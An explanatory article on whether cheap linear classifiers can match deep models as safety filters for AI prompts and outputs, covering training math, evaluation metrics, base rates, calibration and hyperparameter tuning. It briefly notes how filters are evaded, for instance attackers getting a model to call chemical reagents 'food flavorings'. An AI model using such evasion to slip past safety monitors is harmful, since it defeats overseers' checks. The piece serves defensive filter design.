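# Can cheap linear classifiers replace deep models as safety filters for AI outputs, and would that make the filters easier to audit?

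## Safety filters and the classifiers inside them

A safety filter is a classifier that screens text going into or coming out of an AI system and blocks it, flags it or lets it through. Companies put these filters around large language models, the neural networks that generate text in products like ChatGPT, because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes filters as external monitors that check prompts and answers against a safety policy, and that an operator can add without changing the model.

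Most filters today are neural networks, and some are language models with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). A linear classifier is a much older and simpler method. It measures some features of a text, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. This takes very little computation, and anyone with the weights can redo the arithmetic by hand.

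### Where a filter can sit

A filter on the prompt reads the user's request before the model answers. This saves money because the operator doesn't generate answers that would be thrown away. But the filter can judge only the request, not the answer. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts to seven freely downloadable models. They labeled the 41,944 resulting prompt-answer pairs with another language model, which they checked against two human annotators. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious in their source datasets, but only 8.5% of all the prompts drew a harmful answer from any of the seven models. The prompt's label matched the answer's label in 50.46% of pairs, hardly better than chance.

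That figure probably overstates the gap, because two of the four source datasets use "malicious" to mean prompt injection. A prompt injection is text that tries to override a system's instructions, and it need not ask for anything harmful. Stronger evidence of a gap comes from another count in the same study. Of the 509 prompts that produced a harmful answer from at least one model, only 18 did so from all seven, so a label on the prompt alone cannot capture how the models' responses differ.

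A filter on the answer reads what the model wrote. If it waits for the complete answer, the operator has already paid to generate it. Waiting may be unnecessary, since Mishra and colleagues found that their classifiers, given only the first 30% of an answer, reached about 85–95% of their full-answer score. A worse problem is that an answer can look harmless by itself. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attackers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings".

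Hence the filter on the whole exchange, which reads the answer alongside the prompt that led to it. The exchange classifier that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe first assesses the prompt, then keeps rescoring the conversation as the model produces its answer, a batch of tokens at a time. (Tokens are the words and word fragments in which a language model reads and writes.)

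### The linear score

Write the features of a text as a list of numbers x, the weights as a list w of the same length, and the constant as b. The score is

z = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive weight counts as evidence of harm and a negative weight as evidence against it. The score can be any number at all, so Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, pass it through the sigmoid function to get something between 0 and 1:

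σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, which is the usual threshold.

Suppose a toy filter has features for three words, each equal to 1 if the word occurs in the prompt and 0 if not. The weights are +2.1 for "bomb", +0.4 for "recipe" and −1.8 for "bath", and the constant is −1.0. The prompt "bomb recipe" scores 2.1 + 0.4 − 1.0 = 1.5. The sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.82, so the filter blocks the prompt. "Bath bomb recipe", a request about the fizzy balls people drop into bathwater, scores 2.1 + 0.4 − 1.8 − 1.0 = −0.3. Its probability is 0.43, so the filter lets it through.

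The weights have an exact meaning because z is the logarithm of the odds that the text is harmful. Adding "bath" multiplies those odds by e⁻¹·⁸, or about 0.17, whatever else the prompt contains. In this example, the odds fall from roughly 4.5 to 1 to 0.74 to 1. Someone who wants a real bomb recipe and mentions running a bath gets the same score of −0.3 as the hobbyist. A linear classifier can treat the phrase "bath bomb" differently from the two words apart only if its developer adds the phrase as a separate feature.

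### How training sets the weights

To set the weights of a real filter, developers collect texts that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless, and an algorithm searches for the weights that best fit those labels. The two common methods both use the score above but differ in how they measure a bad fit.

Logistic regression uses the cross-entropy loss: −ln p for a harmful text and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, where p is the classifier's probability of harm. If the label on "bomb recipe" is harmful, the toy filter's loss on it is 0.20. If the label is harmless, the loss is 1.70. Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent, a long series of small corrections. For one example, each weight moves by

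learning rate × (y − p) × xⱼ

where y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, and the learning rate sets the size of the steps. Take "bath bomb recipe", labelled harmless, with a learning rate of 0.1. The filter's probability is 0.43 too high, so all three word weights fall by 0.043. "Bath" falls too, although its weight already pointed the right way. Only over many examples do the weights of different words come apart.

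Jurafsky and Martin point out that this loss is convex, so gradient descent from any starting point leads to the minimum without getting stuck in a local one. Neural networks with several layers lack that guarantee. Convexity helps auditors because anyone with the training data and the settings can repeat the fit and should reach the same loss.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) is trained to find the boundary that leaves the widest gap between harmful and harmless texts. Training assigns no loss to a harmful text that scores +1 or higher, or to a harmless text that scores −1 or lower. For any other text, the loss is how far the score falls short of that threshold. "Bomb recipe" at 1.5 has no further influence on the fit, while the harmless "bath bomb recipe" at −0.3 is 0.7 short and still affects the weights. A penalty on large weights keeps the gap wide. The score is not a probability,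 so developers who want one usually fit a sigmoid to the trained SVM's scores, which is called Platt's method. *AlignTree* (2025), a defence against jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model to give answers it was trained to refuse), does this with SVMs.

### Three kinds of feature

Everything so far holds for any linear classifier. But the input x varies a great deal, so three quite different kinds of filter are all called "linear".

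**Word counts.** The usual features are TF-IDF weights, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. For a term t in a text d,

TF-IDF(t, d) = (share of d's words that are t) × log(N / n)

where N is the number of texts in the collection and n the number that contain t. A word that occurs in every text gets log 1 = 0 and drops out. In the worked example of the lecture notes *Text Classification* (2026), each term occurs in two of three documents, so the second factor is log(3/2), about 0.41, and a term that makes up two thirds of a document gets a value of 0.27. A short counting program produces all of this. No neural network is involved.

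*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) builds such features from single words and two-word sequences, up to 20,000 of them, so a phrase like "bath bomb" can have its own weight. The paper describes these features as transparent and suited to overt attack phrases, but says they do not model contextual meaning. A finance example from Choi and colleagues shows the kind of request they can miss: "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations." In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, and the request is for ways to hide it. Choi and colleagues offer the example as a trap for neural filters that lack financial knowledge, so those filters can also miss such requests, although word counts provide less information to a filter.

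**Embeddings.** An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a trained neural network produces to represent a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The network often comes from another developer. The filter's builder leaves it unchanged and trains only a small classifier on the embeddings. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) trains classifiers this way on 26,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The best of those it tried was an ensemble of decision trees, which is shallow but not linear. Shallow classifiers are classical learners with no deep network of their own, such as linear classifiers, tree ensembles, nearest neighbours, and SVMs with curved boundaries.

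**Activations** are the numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes a text. The model being guarded produces them anyway, so using them takes almost no extra computation. A linear classifier on activations is called a linear probe. Cunningham and colleagues write theirs as σ(Wᵀψₜ + b), the same score and sigmoid as before, with the activations at token t in place of the word features. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, instead average the activations over all the tokens of a text and train one probe for each layer of the model. Their full detector then feeds selected activations into a small neural network, so only its first stage is linear. A probe needs access to the model's internals. A business that reaches a model only through its maker's interface cannot build one for that model, although it could run a second, open model on the same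 text and probe that.

### The deep alternatives

Jiao and colleagues divide trained neural filters into two families. The older family consists of encoders, networks that turn a text into a representation from which a final layer computes a score for each label. Developers take an encoder already trained on large amounts of ordinary text and fine-tune it, or train it further, on labelled examples of harm. The encoder in *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) has 0.3 billion parameters. The newer family consists of guard models, language models that are fine-tuned in the same way but generate their verdict as text. Meta's Llama Guard was the first. Zaratiana and colleagues compare their encoder with guard models that have between 7 and 27 billion parameters.

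An operator can also prompt a general-purpose language model, without further training, to judge whether a text is harmful. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems, including both prompted models and specialised filters. The best of each type caught 93–96% of plainly harmful requests and answers. The specialised filters were about five times as fast at the median, but the prompted models tended to be better at catching jailbreaks.

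OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a hybrid, a fine-tuned model that takes a written policy and a text as input and reasons about whether the text violates the policy. A traditional classifier, whether linear or a fine-tuned encoder, learns the policy only indirectly, from examples that people labelled under it, so it must be retrained when the policy changes. However, OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

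Linear and deep filters are more similar in structure than their sizes suggest. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as a series of logistic regression classifiers stacked on top of each other. The extra layers let the network learn its own features, whereas a word-count classifier uses a fixed set.

### Measuring a filter

Take 1,000 prompts of which 100 are harmful, and a filter that flags 120 of them, 80 rightly and 40 wrongly.

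- **Recall** is the share of harmful items that the filter catches: 80 of 100, or 80%. Some papers call it the detection rate.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags: 40 of 900, or 4.4%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful: 80 of 120, or 67%. It depends on how common harm is in the traffic as well as on the filter.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), here 0.73. It lies closer to the lower of the two. Many papers give a macro-averaged F1, which computes the figure separately for the harmful and the harmless class and takes the mean.

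Plain accuracy would be 94%, which sounds better than it is, since a filter that flagged nothing would score 90%.

All of these depend on the threshold. If the toy filter's threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.4, it blocks the bath bomb recipe. A filter's operating point is the threshold it runs at, together with the resulting recall and false positive rate. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, and researchers often prefer it when harmful items are rare.

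### Two questions, and a gap in the evidence

Whether linear classifiers could replace deep filters depends on two questions. The first is whether they can match the deep filters' recall and false positive rate on the text that a filter processes in deployment. The second is what an auditor would gain if they can. An auditor here is someone outside the developer who has to establish what the filter does, why, and how often it errs.

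A linear classifier could conceivably match a deep model as a safety filter. The small encoder of Zaratiana and colleagues averaged an F1 of 87.7 on five sets of prompts, against 89.4 for the best of the much larger guard models, so size seems to help little on those tests. That encoder is still a neural network, though, so its score is not direct evidence about linear classifiers. How easy a linear classifier is to audit probably depends on its features. In a word-count classifier, each weight applies to a word that anyone can look up, whereas a weight on an embedding or an activation applies to an unnamed number produced by another network.

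Much of the evidence also comes from prompts rather than AI outputs. Bassani and Sanchez (2024) assembled 40 test sets for safety filters in *GuardBench*, and 32 of them consist of prompts. They left out social network posts, on which researchers have trained and tested moderation classifiers for a decade or more. Such posts differ from chatbot conversations in style and length, and mostly involve hate and discrimination rather than, for example, weapons or cyberattacks. Collections of harmful AI answers are scarce, and Waibl and colleagues think there is a good reason for this, since people shouldn't share genuinely harmful instructions publicly. They generated their own with an uncensored model and read 200 of the 1,000 harmful pairs. Some recent work on neural filters is more balanced. Zaratiana and colleagues, for example, use four benchmarks for answers and five for prompts. But *Reflex-Guard*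 and *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, the two examples above of shallow classifiers on embeddings and word counts, both classify prompts.

Good results on prompts may not carry over to outputs. When Mishra and colleagues had their fine-tuned classifiers classify each exchange from the prompt alone, Llama Guard's AUPRC fell from 0.885 to 0.052, close to what guessing would give. The other four classifiers' scores fell less, but more than half of the exchanges they flagged were harmless. All five had been trained on prompts and answers together, so a classifier trained only on prompts might have done better.

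## Setting the standard a match must meet

When researchers say that a filter needing little compute matches one needing much more, they usually mean that their F1 scores on a benchmark are similar. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared several filters on 5,924 prompts, 3,168 of them jailbreaks and 2,756 harmless. A linear SVM on counts of words and character sequences got an F1 of 0.964. Gemma-2B, a Google language model they fine-tuned for the task, got 0.974.

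Those scores don't establish a match, because neither predicts how the filter would do on real traffic, where harmful exchanges are probably far rarer than in the test set.

### When harm is rare

The SVM caught 3,034 of the jailbreaks, or 95.8%, and wrongly flagged 95 of the harmless prompts, or 3.4%. Majhi and colleagues calculated these counts from rounded scores, so each may be off by one or so. Suppose an operator runs the SVM on a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. It would catch about 96 of the harmful exchanges and also flag about 34,500 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 0.3% of the flagged exchanges would be harmful.

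For a base rate π, the general formula is

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

In the test set π was 0.53, which is why the SVM's precision there was 97%.

The deep model fails here too. Majhi and colleagues report Gemma-2B's precision (0.978) and recall (0.971), which imply its false positive rate. A recall of 0.971 means it caught about 3,076 jailbreaks. Those were 97.8% of the prompts it flagged, so it flagged about 3,145 in total. The other 69 were harmless, which is 2.5% of all the harmless prompts.

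| Filter | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful exchanges caught, of 100 | Harmless exchanges flagged, of 999,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count SVM | 95.8% | 3.4% | 96 | 34,500 | 0.3% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma-2B | 97.1% | 2.5% | 97 | 25,100 | 0.4% |
| Hypothetical filter with the SVM's recall | 95.8% | 0.1% | 96 | 1,000 | 8.7% |

The gap of one F1 point comes to more than 9,000 extra false alarms per million exchanges. The relative difference in false alarms can also be large when the gap in F1 is small. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) report in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* that their company's guard model comes within one F1 point of the strongest open one while flagging fewer than half as many harmless prompts.

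The result depends heavily on the base rate. About 7% of ToxicChat, a test set of real prompts to a public chatbot demo, is toxic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. At that rate, the SVM's precision would be 68%. But "toxic" is a broad label, and an operator who filters only for help with weapons of mass destruction would presumably face a much lower base rate.

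A filter with a precision of 0.3% can still be worth using. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) scores filters by their expected cost, (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × miss rate, where π is the share of exchanges that are harmful and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the SVM beats having no filter only if λ is above 360, and Gemma-2B only if λ is above about 260. An operator might judge a miss to be that much worse than a false alarm if the concern is nerve agents, but not if it is insults. Even then, the operator would want to know whether a stricter threshold could prevent most of the harm while blocking far fewer people.

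### Choosing the operating point

Tuning a threshold on a benchmark often moves it in the wrong direction for real use. For LightGBM, an ensemble of decision trees on similar features, Majhi and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 on validation data and chose 0.33, which gave the highest F1. A threshold below 0.5 makes sense when more than half of the prompts are jailbreaks, but much less sense when almost none are, unless a missed jailbreak would do serious harm.

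Developers tend to set a filter's threshold by first deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set their exchange classifier's threshold to give a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. This rate includes correct refusals, but it is close to the false positive rate because nearly all of WildChat is presumably harmless. Anthropic was less strict with the previous generation of these filters, described in its *Constitutional Classifiers* paper (2025). It allowed a false positive rate of up to 5% on single-turn WildChat queries and an increase of up to half a percentage point on longer conversations. Its researchers then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

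Deep filters can lose much of their recall at strict thresholds. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) compared prompt-injection detectors at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The paper's own fine-tuned model caught 65.3% of attacks, and PromptGuard, a small neural detector from Meta, caught 9.4%.

The ranking of two filters can also reverse when the permitted false positive rate changes. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model to write out its reasoning before classifying a text as safe or unsafe. At the default threshold, it caught 76.9% of unsafe texts, averaged over nine test sets, with a false positive rate of 15.3%. When they held false positives to 1%, it caught 13.8%. Reasoning generally improved accuracy, but without it the model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts at the 1% rate.

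This is probably because reasoning pushes the model's probabilities towards 0 or 1, even when the model is wrong, so no threshold separates the errors from the correct flags. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at one extreme or the other, and at a 1% false positive rate the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

A linear classifier's scores usually include many intermediate values, so its threshold is easy to adjust. Adjusting it helps only if harmful texts score highest. Majhi and colleagues report each filter at a single threshold, so we don't know how much recall the SVM would keep at 0.1%.

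These results also show that matching a deep model can be a low standard. A linear filter that caught 14% of unsafe texts at a 1% false positive rate would match the reasoning model of Chegini and colleagues, but few operators would want to use either. A standard for replacement therefore needs a minimum recall as well as a comparison with the deep model.

Whatever operating point they choose, developers should set the threshold on data they don't use for the final test. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose their thresholds on validation data by minimising a weighted sum of error rates that gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. They drew the test data from different distributions, so they could not have tuned the thresholds to it.

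### How many test items it takes

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a filter would wrongly flag about three of the 2,756 harmless prompts in the test by Majhi and colleagues, which is too few to measure performance at that rate reliably.

To claim with 95% confidence that a filter's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs to test it on about 3,000 harmless items without a false alarm. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of no false alarms on n harmless items would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. If the filter raises one false alarm, the developer needs roughly 4,700 items.

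Papers sometimes claim more than their number of test queries can support. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports zero false alarms on 125 harmless queries for every model of at least 4 billion parameters, and concludes that these models do not over-block legitimate technical questions. But its 95% interval extends to 2.9%, or 29,000 false alarms per million, which is between the figures for Gemma-2B and the SVM above.

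Measuring a rate takes more data than bounding it. For the 95% margin of error to be a fifth of the rate p itself, the number of harmless items must be about

n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p) / p

which for p = 0.001 is about 96,000. By this standard even large benchmarks are small. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, compare detectors at fixed false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, which is the right kind of comparison, and they collected 19,650 harmless queries. At 0.1% about 20 of those would be false alarms. A count of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.06% to 0.16%. Artificial Analysis used 7,232 prompts, but only 250 of them are safe prompts written to resemble unsafe ones, so a single error there moves the false positive rate by 0.4 points.

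Labeling errors matter more as false positive rates get lower. If one in 1,000 supposedly harmless items is in fact harmful, a perfect filter will appear to have a false positive rate of 0.1%. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives average false positive rates of 0.04% and 0.01% on answers from two models, but notes that its five "benign" datasets may contain some unsafe items, which would make the true rates slightly lower. Testers can correct for this by reading the flagged items, which takes fairly little work. If a filter flags 0.1% of 96,000 ordinary conversations, they have only about 96 to read.

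### When flagging everything scores 0.985

Majhi and colleagues also built a test set from sources the filters had not seen in training. It contains 3,196 jailbreaks and only 100 harmless prompts. A filter that flags every prompt has perfect recall and 97% precision on this set, so its F1 is 0.985.

PromptGuard got an F1 of 0.984 on this set, but it flagged all 100 harmless prompts. Mamba-130M, a small neural network that Majhi and colleagues fine-tuned, got 0.981 and flagged 42 of them. As Majhi and colleagues point out, PromptGuard is useless as a filter despite its slightly higher F1. They warn against relying on F1 alone with such a skewed set.

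A balanced test set reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On their main test set, flagging everything scores 0.697, and PromptGuard scored 0.703 with a false positive rate of about 95%. Hu tested 13 filters on the same roughly 1,400 items, half of them harmful. One filter flagged 85% of the harmless items, and another missed 54% of the harmful ones. A single score does not show which kind of error a filter makes, so a comparison has to report recall and the false positive rate separately.

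### Testing for a match

Before running the test, the developer should set one margin for recall and another for the false positive rate. Each margin is the largest loss that would still count as a match. The developer should choose the false positive margin by considering how many people it would affect. A margin of 0.05 percentage points allows 500 extra false alarms per million harmless exchanges. After the test, the developer computes a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two filters on each measure, and claims a match only if even the linear filter's largest loss in each interval is within the margin.

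The comparison between the SVM and Gemma-2B shows why the margin has to be set before the results are known. The SVM wrongly flagged 26 more harmless prompts than Gemma-2B did, an excess of 0.9 percentage points. The precision of that figure depends on how often the two filters wrongly flagged the same prompts, which Majhi and colleagues don't report for this pair. If the filters never overlapped, the interval runs from about 0 to 1.9 points. If the SVM also flagged every harmless prompt that Gemma-2B flagged, it runs from 0.6 to 1.3. In both cases the SVM passes with a margin of 2 points and fails with a margin of half a point, so someone who chose the margin after seeing the results could decide the outcome. In practice 2 points would be far too generous, since it allows 20,000 extra false alarms per million harmless prompts.

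Both filters should classify the same items, so the overlap between their errors matters. Items that both get right or both get wrong don't show which filter is better, so McNemar's test uses only the items that exactly one filter gets right. If only the first filter misclassifies b items and only the second misclassifies c items, and the filters are equally accurate, then b and c should differ only as much as heads and tails do in b + c coin flips. When Majhi and colleagues compared the SVM with LightGBM, LightGBM alone was right on 90 prompts and the SVM alone on 45. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 10,000 tries. Yet the difference is less than one percentage point of accuracy, which many operators might not care about.

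The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof of a match. McNemar's test found no significant difference between PromptGuard and Mamba-130M on the skewed test set (p = 0.076, above the usual cutoff of 0.05). Mamba-130M alone was right on 59 prompts, and PromptGuard alone was right on 81. But 58 of those 59 prompts were harmless, and all 81 were jailbreaks. PromptGuard was wrong on all 100 harmless prompts, while Mamba-130M was right on 58 of them. The two models differed greatly on each type of prompt, but in opposite directions, so the differences nearly cancelled out. Running the test separately on harmful and harmless prompts avoids this.

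A strict margin requires a large test. Suppose both filters have a false positive rate of exactly 0.1% in the test but never raise the same false alarm. Keeping the confidence interval for the difference within 0.05 percentage points would still take about 31,000 harmless items. If the filters share half of their false alarms, about 15,000 are enough.

Both filters also need the same training data and similar effort spent on tuning. Majhi and colleagues tried three sets of features for their SVMs and added eight hand-designed features, such as the share of capital letters. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B with one fixed configuration, and they acknowledge that a wider search might improve it. Their results therefore show that the SVM comes close to this Gemma-2B, but not necessarily to the best one available. A filter's performance also depends partly on its random starting point in training. Kramár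 and colleagues trained probes from many starting points and kept those that did best on validation data, and anyone who does this for one filter should do it for the other.

The two filters must also enforce the same policy. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of zero on the main test set of Majhi and colleagues. They attribute this to its 14 harm categories, which don't cover prompts that merely tell a model to ignore its instructions. The SVM's lead of 0.964 over it therefore isn't evidence that word counts detect harmful content better.

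### Calibration

A filter is calibrated if its probabilities match how often texts are actually harmful. For example, of the texts it gives an 80% chance of being harmful, 80% should be harmful. Calibration matters to an operator who sets the threshold by weighing misses against false alarms. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should flag any text with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful, but that rule works only if the probabilities are accurate.

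The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, the probability the filter gives to its own verdict, and computes

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − average confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m. If a filter is 95% confident about every text and right about 80% of them, its ECE is 15%.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found that they tended to be overconfident. The best average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on answers. Even a model that classified well could be poorly calibrated. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) similarly reports that WildGuard and the newer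 Qwen3Guard were among the strongest classifiers it tested but had less reliable confidence. It also counts the errors that a filter makes with over 90% confidence, which is arguably more useful because an operator is unlikely to send those cases for a second look.

Miscalibration is often easy to reduce. Temperature scaling divides the score z by a constant T before the sigmoid, which makes an overconfident filter less confident without changing the order of its scores. Hu found that this cut the ECE of six general-purpose language models by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Poor calibration is therefore a weak reason to replace a deep filter with a linear one, unless the deep filter has had the same correction as the linear one.

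However, a filter calibrated on a test set becomes miscalibrated when the base rate of harmful text changes. Suppose a filter is perfectly calibrated on data that are 53% harmful, and gives some text a 99% chance of being harmful. If only 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, and harmful and harmless texts otherwise look the same as before, the correct probability for that text is under 1%. Subtracting about 9.3 from the constant b in logistic regression corrects for this without changing any weights.

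### Results by type of harm

A filter can match another on average and still fail completely on one kind of harm. Hu found that ShieldGemma, a guard model whose policy covers four types of harm, missed 50.2% of harmful items overall and most of the harmful items in a dataset with 14 categories. The reasoning model of Chegini and colleagues had an average recall of 13.8% at a 1% false positive rate, but its recall ranged from 27.3% on ToxicChat to zero on two sets of AI answers.

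An output filter's results can also depend on which model wrote the answers. When Liu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on answers from ten models, its F1 ranged from 60.0% for Llama 2 to 91.2% for Starling. Part of that spread may be an artefact of how often each model refuses, because more refusals mean fewer harmful answers, and F1 tends to fall when harmful answers are rarer. Recall and false positive rates for each model would show whether it is.

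Reporting results separately for each topic requires more test data. If a filter catches 45 of 50 harmful answers about explosives, its true recall on that topic could be anywhere from 78% to 97%. A developer who wants to claim that a linear classifier matches a deep model on the most dangerous topics needs several hundred harmful examples for each one, which are the examples researchers are least willing to publish.

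## Tuning a shallow classifier, and the record against deep networks

Before training a classifier, a developer has to choose settings such as how heavily to penalise large weights. Tuning means searching for the settings that work best on data kept apart from the test set, and it can reverse a comparison between methods. Fu and Menzies (2017), in *Easy over Hard*, revisited a published comparison in which a deep network had beaten an SVM by a wide margin. After they tuned the SVM for ten minutes, it scored higher than the network.

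Other researchers later repeated the experiment with more data, more careful cleaning and a newer network, so we know more than usual about how far the result holds.

### The Stack Overflow experiment

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask and answer each other's questions. A 2016 paper led by Bowen Xu set the task of predicting how two of its threads relate to each other, where a thread is a question with all its answers. There are four classes:

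- **Duplicate:** both threads ask the same question.
- **Direct link:** one thread helps to answer the question in the other.
- **Indirect link:** one thread gives related information but no direct answer.
- **Isolated:** the threads have nothing to do with each other.

The data consisted of 6,400 pairs of threads for training and 1,600 for testing, and each class made up a quarter of both sets.

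Xu's team trained a convolutional network, a neural network whose filters respond to short sequences of words, here one to nine words long. For comparison, they trained an SVM on the same kind of word vectors. These came from word2vec, a small neural network that learns a list of numbers for each word by predicting the words around it. Fu and Menzies trained their own word2vec model on 100,000 threads about the programming language Java and represented each thread as the sum of its word vectors.

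Their SVM was therefore a classifier on embeddings. Adding up the vectors discards the order of the words, which the network could use.

### The settings of an SVM

Training a linear SVM means finding the weights w and constant b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C × Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢzᵢ)

where zᵢ is the score of training example i, and yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on its class. The first term is the penalty on large weights, the sum is the total loss on the training examples, and the setting C determines how much that loss counts. A small C gives a simple boundary that gets more training examples wrong. A large C gives a boundary that fits the training examples closely, including their labelling errors and other accidents. When there are four classes, the software combines several SVMs that each separate two groups.

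An SVM doesn't have to be linear. Its score can also take the form

z = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

where x is the new text, the xᵢ are training examples, and αᵢ is the importance that training gives to each of them. The kernel K measures how similar two texts are. If K is the plain product xᵢ·x, the sum simplifies to w·x + b and the classifier is linear. With other kernels it doesn't simplify, and the boundary can curve. The most common of these is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

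K(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²)

The setting γ (gamma) controls how fast similarity falls with distance. If the squared distance between two texts is 10, their similarity is 0.95 with γ = 1/200, so each strongly affects how the classifier scores the other. With γ = 1, their similarity drops to about 0.00005, and each has almost no effect on the other's score.

The 2016 SVM used an RBF kernel with γ fixed at 1/200. Its developers mentioned a grid search over the other settings but gave no details. Fu and Menzies searched more widely, allowing four kernels (linear, polynomial, RBF and sigmoid) and varying C from 1 to 50 and γ from 0 to 1. They also varied coef0, a constant in the polynomial and sigmoid kernels, from 0 to 1.

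### Differential evolution

A grid search tries every combination of a few values chosen in advance, so it can miss good values between them. Fu and Menzies instead used differential evolution, which starts with random candidates and makes new ones from the differences between them. They started with 40 candidates, ten for each of the four settings being tuned, and each candidate specified a value for all four (C, kernel, γ and coef0).

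The algorithm then tries to replace each candidate in turn. It picks three others at random, called a, b and c here, and builds a challenger from them. Majumder, Balaji and colleagues (2018), in *500+ Times Faster Than Deep Learning*, who reused the method, give the rule for a numerical setting as

new value = a + f × (c − b)

They set f to 0.75 and applied the rule to each setting with a probability of 0.3. Otherwise the challenger kept the old candidate's value for that setting.

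Suppose the old candidate has C = 8 and γ = 0.05, and the three others have C = 20, 12 and 32. If the rule applies to C but not to γ, the challenger gets C = 20 + 0.75 × (32 − 12) = 35 and keeps γ = 0.05. The kernel is a name, which the algorithm can't add or subtract, so it copies any changed kernel from one of the other candidates.

The algorithm trains an SVM with the challenger's settings and measures its F1 on separate tuning data. If the challenger scores higher than the old candidate, it replaces that candidate. The search ends when no new challengers do better. The steps are large at first because the candidates are far apart, and they get smaller as the candidates gather around good values.

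Fu and Menzies trained on 5,760 of the 6,400 training pairs and used the other 640 for tuning. They did this ten times, with a different 640 each time, and averaged the results on the 1,600 test pairs, which played no part in the tuning.

Differential evolution needs only a score for each candidate group of settings, so a developer can use it to maximise anything measurable, though it isn't guaranteed to find the best settings. The developer of a safety filter could search for the highest recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% instead of the highest F1, although 640 tuning examples would be far too few to measure a rate that low.

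### A better score in ten minutes

Fu and Menzies first rebuilt the original SVM to check that they had understood it. Their version got an overall F1 of 0.650, close to the published 0.656. Tuning then raised the F1 to 0.899.

| F1 by class | Original SVM | Convolutional network | Tuned SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 0.663 | 0.898 | 0.878 |
| Direct link | 0.488 | 0.824 | 0.841 |
| Indirect link | 0.873 | 0.805 | 0.969 |
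| Isolated | 0.600 | 0.849 | 0.909 |
| Overall | 0.656 | 0.841 | 0.899 |

Training the network had taken 14 hours. Tuning, training and testing the SVM took 10 minutes on a similar computer, which is 84 times as fast.

The network still did slightly better on duplicates. It also found more of the direct links, with a recall of 0.903 against the SVM's 0.828, but its direct-link predictions were correct less often. Overall, the SVM classified 89.7% of the test pairs correctly and the network 84.2%. With 1,600 pairs, that gap is more than four standard errors, so chance in the test sample is unlikely to explain it.

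However, about three quarters of the SVM's net lead came from indirect links, a class on which even the original SVM had beaten the network. So that class suited the SVM, or the network was particularly weak on it.

### One classifier per cluster

Majumder and colleagues made training faster still by dividing the data into clusters. They used k-means, which places k centres among the examples, assigns each example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. To choose k, they used the GAP statistic, which measures how much more tightly the examples gather around their centres than random data would. The preferred k is the one with the largest difference. They tried 3 to 15 clusters and settled on 13.

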